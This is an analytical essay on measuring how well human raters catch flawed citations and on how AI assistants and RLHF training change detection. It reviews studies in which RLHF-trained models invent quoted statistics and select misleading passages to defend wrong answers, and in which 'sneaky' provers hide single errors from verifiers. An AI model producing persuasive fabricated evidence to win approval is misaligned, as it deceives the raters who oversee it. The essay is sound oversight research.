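Raters with the critic found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without it. The paper describes this as 50% more often, but 45 is about 67% more than 27. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is roughly 4 to 32 points.

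The writers judged 71% of the assisted raters' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted raters'. But assisted raters made more criticisms overall, so they also made more invalid ones, about 0.39 per summary compared with 0.23. The false-alarm rate can go up even when the share of valid flags stays the same, which is one reason to include clean controls.

Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that a critic missed the bug in at least one of three tries, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. Most of the training data for the new critic, CriticGPT, came from code altered this way.

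CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes per item, and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues think the gap was mostly because people wrote shorter reviews, and partly because the reviewers didn't know some of the software libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. Fifty minutes is far more than most raters get for a citation, so a longer time limit may not be enough for difficult flaws.

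The researchers also tested teams, in which a contractor edited the critic's review. On natural bugs, the teams' reviews were more complete than reviews by people working alone and about as complete as the critic's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than the critic's reviews, but more than reviews by people working alone. Contractors often deleted the critic's comments and less often added their own. They seemed better at filtering out false problems than at finding what the critic had missed.

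The critics did not help significantly in a harder test. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a programming problem was correct, without running either one. The researchers suspect the critics didn't help because many solutions were sampled to find suitable pairs, while the critic wrote only one review of each. RLHF could create a similar imbalance, because a huge number of answers are sampled during training and the ones that raters approve are reinforced.

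### Second reviews of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers that a first contractor had rated flawless.

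The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, while the 6% seems to cover "flawless" answers in general. We therefore can't conclude that the critique made reviewers four times as likely to notice a flaw.

Suppose that second reviewers working without critiques would mark down 60 of 1,000 such answers, or 6%, and that the critic flags problems in 250 of the 1,000, including all 60. Reviewers would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers even if they never saw the critiques. The critic would have been useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but it wouldn't have helped anyone see a flaw. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have shown the critiques to a random half of the people reviewing the flagged answers.

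### Inserted and natural bugs

The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the natural ones, and more severe on average. But the natural bugs all came from answers that a rater had already scored low, with a clear explanation of what was wrong. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about natural bugs that raters overlook, which are the ones a rating team most needs to know about.

Asking contractors to insert bugs that the critic sometimes missed made the bugs harder to catch, as the filtering did in *FLAWS*. Flaws chosen this way make an assistant look worse than it is.

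Training an assistant on planted flaws can create a bias in the other direction. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, so it did relatively better on inserted bugs than on natural ones. An assistant trained on planted citations could likewise become very good at catching planted flaws while missing flaws the editors never thought to make. The team should test the assistant on some natural flaws held out of its training.

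McAleese and colleagues checked for give-aways in their altered code by training classifiers to tell it from unaltered code. Small classifiers did poorly at this. If a small classifier can easily pick out a team's planted citations, the editing has probably left a trace that raters could learn to recognize too.

### Evidence and verdicts

An assistant can show the rater what it found without saying whether a claim is true. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of a fact-checking assistant to see which parts of its output helped. It used natural errors from a set of 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini models had written and skilled raters had labeled accurate or inaccurate.

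The assistant searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Working alone, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the runs agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, where a team would most want human judgment, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

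Different groups of raters then saw different parts of the assistant's output. Search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy on the 280 sentences from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's verdict was right, even though raters didn't see the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it. This difference was not statistically significant, so there was no sign that the evidence reduced accuracy, though a small reduction is still possible.

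Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right. But when it was wrong, raters showed over-reliance, meaning they followed it and did significantly worse than raters with no help. The gains and losses largely canceled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A verdict with a confidence score caused over-reliance even without the reasoning.

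It's unclear how well these results carry over to citations. Jain and colleagues counted the assistant as wrong if its final verdict was wrong, but the passages it quoted may still have been useful. The assistant's mistakes also included both accepting inaccurate sentences and rejecting accurate ones. Evidence might help raters with one kind of mistake and hurt with the other, and the average would not show this.

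The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, the unassisted accuracy of raters from the same pool had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. Evidence no longer gave a significant improvement on the difficult sentences. The fullest version of the assistant, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made raters worse overall, cutting the odds of a correct rating by about 27%. That would lower a rater's accuracy from 75% to about 69%. A team that tests an assistant on new raters should therefore test it again a few months later.

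Jain and colleagues got the best results by using the assistant's verdict when it was confident and sending the other sentences to people who saw only the evidence. With a majority vote among those people, accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone. The researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones. A rating team could save a lot of time this way, but no rater would see the citations that the assistant confidently got wrong. The team should therefore send planted citations through the whole process, including the part that no human checks.

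*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a newer model, also found that people gained most when the model was right. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to questions on which the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model's top answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but I think that is too strong, since people didn't do worse than without help.

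AI assistance can still help reviewers overall, even when they follow some of its mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court cases, people caught most of an assistant's incorrect recommendations, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the incorrect ones they followed.

Raters may do better if they form their own view first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on AI advice less when they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They rarely revised their own ratings, which limits both the harm from bad advice and the benefit of good advice.

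### Automatic citation checkers

Citation checkers usually give a verdict, and most check only whether a source exists and whether its details are right. *CiteAudit* tested several checkers on two sets of references. One contained 2,500 references that the researchers had altered and 3,586 real ones. The other came from scholarly manuscripts and contained 467 references with natural flaws and 2,889 real ones.

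| Checker | Altered references caught | False alarms in that set | Natural flaws caught | False alarms in manuscripts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 17% | 72% | 47% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own system | 97% | 4% | 95% | 5% |

GPT-5.2 rejected none of the real references in the first set but almost half of those in the manuscripts, where references are often messy or incomplete. A rating team that tested its checker only on tidy references could badly underestimate the false-alarm rate. The team should take its clean controls from the policy's own answers and keep the original formatting.

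*CiteAudit* offers weak evidence that its altered references resemble natural flaws. The paper's argument is that GPTZero, a commercial checker, caught 72.4% of both. But GPT-5.2's catch rate was 13 points lower for natural flaws than for altered references, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 24 points lower.

More recent models do better, though results depend a lot on the setup. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on 14 kinds of error, mostly planted. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 91% of the flawed references and rejected 15% of the real ones. GPT-5.4 caught 77% and rejected 23%. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, GPT-5.5 caught 97% of altered references and rejected 6% of real ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87% and rejected 2%.

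Claude's false-alarm rate may have differed partly because the second study let it put doubtful references in a middle category, which it did with another 5% of the real ones. Kim and colleagues also found that rewording the instructions could change a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. A team therefore can't assume that a published rate for its assistant will apply to its own queue.

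Giving a model access to databases can increase false alarms. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate more than tripled, to 43%, when it could search several databases, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one of them had no match. Many real papers are missing from at least one database. Kim and colleagues caught 99% of flawed references, with about 4% false alarms, by running a rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain references to a model. They treat this result as an upper bound because they designed the rule-based checker alongside the test.

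False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. If 2% of references are flawed, about nine in ten of Claude Opus 4.7's flags in the *HALLMARK* setup would be wrong. Raters would spend much of their time checking good references and might start ignoring the flags.

None of these checkers would catch the Osei trial, because it exists and its details are correct. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) likewise notes that a database search can expose an invented legal case but not a real one that fails to support the argument. Other automatic checkers judge whether a source supports the claim, but they often disagree. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026), researchers ran three checkers on 300 sentences with naturally occurring citations. One checker accepted as supported between 60% and 80% of the citations that another flagged.

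AI checkers can also agree poorly with people. *GANDR* (2026) compared an AI checker of legal claims with two law-trained annotators. Of 35 claims the AI labeled "miscited," the annotators' agreed label was the same for only 15. They often agreed with the AI that a claim lacked full support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. An assistant's flag can therefore be useful even when its explanation is wrong, but a rater who copies the explanation hasn't necessarily understood the flaw.

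Some flaws may escape every available assistant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. In each of the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. An answer that cites Osei without mentioning the night shift also leaves out something important, so several assistants might miss it for the same reason. Combining assistants would probably catch more flaws, but Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it's unclear how many more of those it would produce.

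### Scoring by what the assistant flagged

Raters with an AI assistant may catch more of the flaws it flags and fewer of the ones it misses. An overall detection rate averages these two effects, so a team should report separate rates for flagged and missed flaws. It should also separate the results for sound citations that the assistant flags from those for sound citations it accepts.

To measure how AI assistance changes what raters catch, the team runs the assistant once on every planted citation and clean control and saves its output. A random half of the raters see that output, and the other half judge the same citations without it. The team reuses the saved output because the assistant may flag a citation on one run and miss it on the next.

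The unassisted group is necessary because flaws that the assistant misses are probably harder for people as well. If assisted raters catch 90% of the flaws it flags and 30% of those it misses, some of that gap would exist without any over-reliance. Here is an invented example with 400 plants and 400 clean controls, each judged once with the assistant and once without:

| Type of citation | Number | Raters flag, without assistant | Raters flag, with assistant |
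|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed, assistant flags it | 280 | 200 (71%) | 252 (90%) |
| Flawed, assistant misses it | 120 | 60 (50%) | 36 (30%) |
| **All flawed citations** | **400** | **260 (65%)** | **288 (72%)** |
| Sound, assistant wrongly flags it | 40 | 4 (10%) | 16 (40%) |
| Sound, assistant accepts it | 360 | 16 (4%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| **All sound citations** | **400** | **20 (5%)** | **25 (6%)** |

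With the assistant, overall detection rises from 65% to 72%, and false alarms barely change. But raters now catch only 30% of the flaws that the assistant misses, down from 50%, and they wrongly flag 40% of the sound citations that it flags, up from 10%. A team that looked only at the totals would miss both problems.

Whether the assistant helps overall depends on the share of flaws it flags, $a$. The overall detection rate is

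$$D = a D_{\text{flagged}} + (1-a) D_{\text{missed}}$$

where $D_{\text{flagged}}$ and $D_{\text{missed}}$ are the raters' detection rates for flaws that the assistant flags and misses. The assistant flags 70% of the plants in this example. Suppose it flags only 40% of natural flaws, and the raters' rates within each group stay the same. Detection of natural flaws would then be about 59% without the assistant and 54% with it. The break-even point is about 52%. A team that used only easy plants could adopt an assistant that makes its raters worse at their real job.

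The same calculation applies to the prevalence correction. If assisted raters produced the flags, the team needs assisted raters' detection and false-alarm rates, measured on planted flaws that the assistant flags about as often as natural ones.

Reporting the groups separately requires more plants. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the catch rate from 50% to 40% on the assistant's misses, the team needs about 385 missed plants in each group of raters. If the assistant misses 30% of plants, that means about 1,280 plants per group, before allowing for clustering. The team could use fewer plants by running the assistant on a large pool of candidates, keeping a higher share of the ones it misses, and weighting the results. As with other hard plants, experts should check the missed ones with extra care.

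Sound citations that the assistant flags are also scarce. With only 40 of them, the 95% interval around the assisted raters' 40% false-alarm rate runs from about 26% to 55%. The team can find more by running the assistant on a large set of citations that experts have verified.

These false alarms may follow a pattern. Kim and colleagues found that many models wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on newer papers. If raters followed such an assistant, they would mark down answers for citing recent research, and RLHF would teach the policy not to cite it.

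The assistant could also miss a larger share of the policy's flaws as training continues, even if the assistant itself doesn't change. In the example, assisted raters approve 70% of the flawed citations that the assistant misses but only 10% of those it flags, so RLHF would favor answers whose flaws the assistant can't detect.

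## How the evidence style a model learns changes detection

Training can favor flaws that raters miss, even when the raters work without an assistant. The flaws left after training are mostly the kind raters overlook, so detection can fall even if raters are as careful as before.

### Selection for missed flaws

Suppose half of the policy's flawed citations appear in plainly worded answers, where raters catch 90% of them. The other half appear in answers with long quotations and exact figures, where raters catch 40%. The overall detection rate is 65%. Now suppose the developers train the policy in the simplest possible way, by discarding every answer that raters flagged and teaching the policy to write like the rest. Raters approved 10% of the plainly worded flaws and 60% of the others, so flaws with quotations and figures are now six times as common as plain ones. The detection rate for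 the new version's flaws is

$$\frac{1 \times 90\% + 6 \times 40\%}{7} \approx 47\%$$

A second round of the same training brings it down to about 41%.

More generally, let $D$ be the detection rate and $V$ the variance of the catch rate from one flaw to another. One round of this training changes the detection rate to

$$D' = D - \frac{V}{1-D}$$

In the example, $V$ is 0.0625, which gives 0.65 − 0.0625/0.35, or 0.47 again. Detection falls faster when an answer's style has more effect on what raters notice. If raters caught every kind of flaw equally often, $V$ would be zero and selection would have no effect on detection.

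Fewer flawed citations can get past raters even when the detection rate falls. In the running example, 11.7% of citations are flawed, and discarding the flagged answers cuts that to 4.6%. Raters miss 35% of the flaws at first, or 4.1% of all citations. Later they miss 53% of the flaws, but there are fewer flaws by then, so the misses are about 2.5% of all citations.

This only works if the policy can write a sound citation in place of a bad one. When no good source exists, or the policy's search fails to find one, a citation can win approval only if raters miss its flaw. The policy also keeps trying new answers during RLHF, so it may find a style that hides flaws better than any in the original mix.

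### Assertive wording

Training can select for a style that hides errors only if some styles hide them better than others. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early test of this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They told language models to answer cautiously or assertively, then had crowdworkers who hadn't seen the instruction mark factual errors in the answers. The crowdworkers could look things up on Google or Wikipedia, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The errors occurred naturally in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

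| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If the researchers' sample was typical, crowdworkers caught at most 57% of the errors in cautious answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in assertive ones. The true rates are lower if some of what they marked as errors were not errors. These estimates are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so crowdworkers had less to check.

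Hosking and colleagues also found that people gave assertive answers higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. Training on such ratings could therefore make a model more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. But the models differed in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

### Detection before and after RLHF

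In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after a training run. The errors occurred naturally in reading comprehension and programming tasks.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, too long for most people to read in full. In the programming task, ten college students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

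The researchers trained one reading model with a reward model built for the task and another with a general reward model built from votes on the website Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot, people usually wrote only two or three simple tests, and this reward matched their verdicts almost as closely as their verdicts matched each other.

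| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of wrong answers that people caught, counting "unsure" as a catch, fell from 59% to 35% in the first setting, from 53% to 30% in the second, and from 70% to 52% in the third. People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

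Several checks suggest that the rise in acceptance came from changes in the answers rather than in the raters. Wen and colleagues calculated acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. The raters didn't know which version had written an answer. They used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds versus 540. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes on the trained model's answers.

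The researchers also found that the model made up evidence in its reading arguments both before and after training. Some of the early evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant, but it became more convincing after training. For example, one question asked about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. The model first defended the wrong answer with general reasoning about publishers' costs. After training, it defended the same answer with invented statistics, formatted as quotations, on how much open access would add to the British and Australian economies. One rater wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

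The trained model also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Even raters who tried to check the evidence against the passage had trouble with these. The made-up quotations correspond to fabricated citations, and the selective ones to non-supporting citations. The model's arguments also became more consistent with training. In one case, the untrained model started by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B, which a rater could notice without looking at the passage.

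Training changed the programs in a similar way. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so raters relied more on their tests. If raters only check that a cited source exists, a model could likewise learn to cite real sources that don't support its claims.

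### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports a serious problem with the reading results, found by inspecting the code. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story.

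The code cut each story off so early that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the policy couldn't have answered about 86–88% of the questions from the text that was left. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, their models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. A policy that can't find the right answer can still improve its argument, so this setup strongly favored persuasion.

They then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

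In a further test, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but cut the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. Restoring the stories therefore explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the switch of model or another change seems to have prevented the decline.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original authors replied that they had set the limits deliberately. They argued that real raters also work with limited information, and that judges in some earlier research hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was right, and that the 2024 paper never mentioned the limits.

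The critique is weaker for programming. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain the programming model, so the effect of these limits is unknown. They also didn't repeat the human study for either task. Nobody has tested whether people would be better or worse at catching the corrected reading model's mistakes.

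The human measurements still show that a change in how a model argues can lower detection substantially, since people accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models while working at least as hard. It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would produce such a change, or one as large. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in practice.

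One of the two faults, a reward model that never sees the story, is fairly realistic for citations because a rater who never opens the source is in the same position. The other, truncated stories, is less typical because a policy that searches the web can usually read the page it cites. Selection for missed flaws should be strongest when raters don't open the sources and the policy hasn't found a good one.

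### Training for answers that are easy to check

Training can make a model's evidence hard to check even when no reward depends on persuading anyone. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model on grade-school math with a reward only for correct final answers. The model became very accurate, but its written solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people with 45 seconds per solution made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging solutions from before the training.

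The researchers then turned the training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earns a reward for convincing the verifier, either with correct solutions in its "helpful" role or with incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick is less likely to work again.

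Ordinary RLHF rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one if the reward model scores it as correct, whereas a helpful prover gets no reward for a wrong solution, however convincing. Training a helpful prover requires knowing which solutions are correct, which is easy to check in grade-school math but takes a lot of work for citations.

In the main human study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments, with a limit of 45 seconds per judgment. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those from before the training, even though the prover now solved many more problems.

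The sneaky solutions are closer to planted errors, since they are deliberately wrong. People's accuracy on these was fairly high at first and fell as training went on. Early sneaky solutions often had several absurd steps, while later ones could have just one small mistake. One late solution calculates how much paint two roommates need to cover 1,150 square feet if a gallon covers 400. Its only mistake is giving 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the roommates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

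The fall in accuracy is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot study with only ten people. They had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over a month, so they may have been more tired or more practiced by the later rounds. In the same pilot, Kirchner and colleagues tested a version of the game that more closely resembled RLHF, with a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier. They found no significant change in people's accuracy over the rounds. This result has the same weaknesses, but it does not support the idea that training for approval always makes errors harder for people to see.

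The helpful prover's solutions were easy to check, but it achieved only about half the accuracy gain that came from training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the original accuracies as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for training for correctness alone. In Kim and Lee's rerun with smaller models, the accuracies were 22.3% and 57.0%, a wider gap.

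Kim and Lee nearly eliminated the loss in performance by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and a second, the translator, rewrites each solution to make it easier to check while keeping its final answer. Together, the models scored 56.9%. A citation system could work the same way, with a second model attaching the exact passage and enough context to judge it. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge, so the benefit to raters is still a guess.

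### Keeping old plants beside new ones

If raters see the old evidence style first and the new style later, a drop in detection could come from a change in the raters or from the change in style. Kirchner and colleagues' pilot had this problem too. Planting flaws in both styles during the same period separates the two causes.

Suppose a team makes 800 planted citations from the policy's answers in January. It shows 400 to raters, who catch 70% of them, and withholds the other 400 so that no rater can remember them. By June, the policy has learned to give longer quotations, more figures and firmer conclusions. The team makes 400 new plants from the June policy's answers and mixes them into the queue with the 400 it withheld. Raters still catch 70% of the January plants, but only 45% of the June ones.

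The total change splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{45 - 70}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{(70 - 70)}_{\text{raters}} + \underbrace{(45 - 70)}_{\text{style}}$$

The first bracket compares the same kind of plant in two periods, and the second compares two kinds of plant in the same period. Here the raters seem unchanged and the new style accounts for the whole drop. Other results would point to other causes:

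| January plants in January | January plants in June | June plants in June | Most likely explanation |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 70% | 70% | 45% | The new style hides flaws better |
| 70% | 45% | 45% | Raters or their working conditions changed |
| 70% | 58% | 45% | Both |
| 70% | 85% | 70% | Raters improved, but the new style is harder |

A team that used only the January plants would see no change in the first row and conclude that there was no problem. If it used only fresh plants, it couldn't tell the first three rows apart.

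With 400 independent plants in each group, the 25-point gap between the old and new plants has a 95% interval of about 18 to 32 points, so it is almost certainly real. The claim of "still 70%" is less certain, because the change between January and June has a margin of error of about six points. Clustering by rater would widen both intervals.

The last row of the table has another possible explanation. Once the rest of the queue has moved to the new style, a January answer may look odd, and raters may check it more carefully. The team should also keep some sound January answers as controls, so that the old style isn't a sign of a flaw.

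The test also needs sound citations in the June style as controls. Suppose raters wrongly flag 5% of sound citations in January-style answers. If they also flag 5% in June-style answers, their sensitivity ($d'$) drops from about 2.2 to 1.5. But if they flag only 1% in June-style answers, $d'$ is still about 2.2, and the new style has only made them more trusting. A warning about confident-sounding answers might help in that case, while raters whose $d'$ has dropped probably need more time or better tools.

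Tests of AI systems have the same difficulty with old examples. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), one AI model defended wrong answers to hard science questions, and a smaller model had to decide whether to accept them. The smaller model accepted 6.1% of them. It accepted 9.1% when the researchers also told the first model that its opponent was smaller and that it should keep up a convincing defense. They caution that these rates apply only to the two strategies they tested and don't rule out a higher rate for a model that adapts to its opponent. Likewise, the rate at which raters miss flawed citations planted in January doesn't rule out a higher rate after the policy has spent five months adapting to them.

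Wen and colleagues found a similar limitation in an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector identified flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model trained with RLHF.

### Matching the two sets

The comparison between old and new plants is only fair if both sets contain the same types of flaw. Suppose style has no effect at all, and raters catch 90% of fabricated citations and 40% of non-supporting ones in either style. The two sets might still look like this:

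| Flaw type | Detection rate in both styles | Share of January plants | Share of June plants |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fabricated | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Non-supporting | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| **Overall detection rate** | | **70%** | **45%** |

The totals are the same as before, but the whole drop comes from the mix of flaws. This could easily happen if the team copied the policy's natural mix each time, because training tends to remove the fabrications that raters catch. To measure the effect of style, the team should give both sets the same mix or compare the detection rates for each type of flaw. Estimating how many flawed citations get through still requires June's natural mix.

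Flaws of the same type also need to be about equally difficult. One non-supporting citation may be obvious from the paper's abstract, while another may be apparent only from a footnote. The team can match planted flaws on the length of the source, where the problem appears and how long an expert needs to confirm it. It shouldn't match them on how often raters catch them, because that would remove the difference it wants to measure.

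The best-controlled comparison uses the same flaw in both styles. In the January version, an answer might say that naps help people remember new words and cite Osei without further detail. The June version would quote Osei's sentence about improved recall, add the size of the improvement and call the finding well established. Neither would mention the night shift. Each rater would see only one version, chosen at random. If raters caught the flaw in 70% of the plain versions and 45% of the elaborate ones across many such pairs, the difference would come from the style, since the source and the flaw are the same.

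## Real fabricated citations that reviewers missed

Published papers contain fabricated citations that reviewers missed during ordinary review, and several teams have searched for them. These flaws all occurred naturally rather than being planted for a study. Nearly all are references to papers that don't exist or references with badly wrong details.

### The NeurIPS 2025 papers

In January 2026, GPTZero, the company whose citation checker was tested in *CiteAudit*, published *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and listed 100 hallucinated references. At least three reviewers had evaluated each paper. The company's page gives the number of affected papers as "over 51" in one place and as 53 in the heading of the list. The higher figure is about 1.1% of the papers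 scanned.

The tool flags a reference if it can't find the source on the web or in academic databases, or if the reference only partly matches a real paper. A member of the company's team then checked every flag by hand, according to *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026). The company calls the tool more than 99% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret. If fewer than one reference in a hundred is fake, a tool that never flagged anything would also be more than 99% accurate.

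Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, ran their own checker on 50 of these papers. It confirmed 71 of the 100 references and failed to read the titles of three. Someone had already corrected the other 26. It also found 36 hallucinated references that weren't on GPTZero's list. The list therefore seems to contain few false alarms but to be incomplete, even for the papers it covers. (GPTZero says it found hundreds and published 100, so it may have known about some of the 36.)

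In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted the 100 references by how they were built. In 66, nothing matched a real work. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real title with invented authors. In four, the main problem was a working link or identifier that led to a different paper. Two had unfilled placeholders, and in one the main problem was a plausible title that belongs to no real paper.

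Ansari also reports that every reference combined at least two kinds of deception, and argues that this explains why reviewers missed them. But the coding procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary label, so it's no surprise that all 100 had two. Ansari did all the coding alone. The study had no comparison group of fabricated references that reviewers had caught, so we can't tell whether the missed ones were unusually deceptive.

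Some of the fabricated citations were crude, with authors named "Firstname Lastname" or "John Doe and Jane Smith," or identifiers ending in "XXXX." A reviewer who read these citations would probably have noticed the problem, so most likely nobody read them.

The origin of a fabricated reference can also be uncertain. Ansari found that one of the 100 had appeared earlier in a preprint, and suggests that a language model learned it there. However, the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the same paper. The authors may have kept their own bad reference.

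### Larger audits of conference papers

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, used a stricter definition and still found more cases. They counted a reference only if the work didn't exist or the author list was substantially wrong, and ignored errors in the year or venue. Their software compared each reference with several databases, then searched the web for the ones it couldn't match. In 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, had at least two likely hallucinated references.

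Even a low rate of false alarms could greatly inflate a figure like this. The NeurIPS papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked had about 53 references each. If a checker wrongly flagged 0.7% of references at random, about one paper in twenty would have two or more flags even if every reference was real. Stringhini and Blackburn's own tool wrongly flagged about 2.6% of sound references before they reviewed its output. False alarms probably don't explain the whole result in *Phantom References*, because the rate it reports rose at several conferences after the release of ChatGPT, which a constant false-alarm rate would not produce.

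Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, put much more human work into removing false alarms. They ran 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight AI and security conferences through software that looked for a closely matching title. It flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month reviewing these, checking each at least twice. They found that 1,301 were valid, 490 were to websites and other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 603 couldn't be traced to any real work. In all, 604 papers (1.07%) had at least one invalid reference.

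To look for misses, the researchers checked 400 references that the software had accepted, and all were valid. But a sample of this size can't rule out many misses. The 95% Wilson interval for 0 misses in 400 runs up to about 1%, which would be 22,000 of 2.2 million references, about thirty times as many as they found. The software also compared only titles, so it would accept a real title with invented authors.

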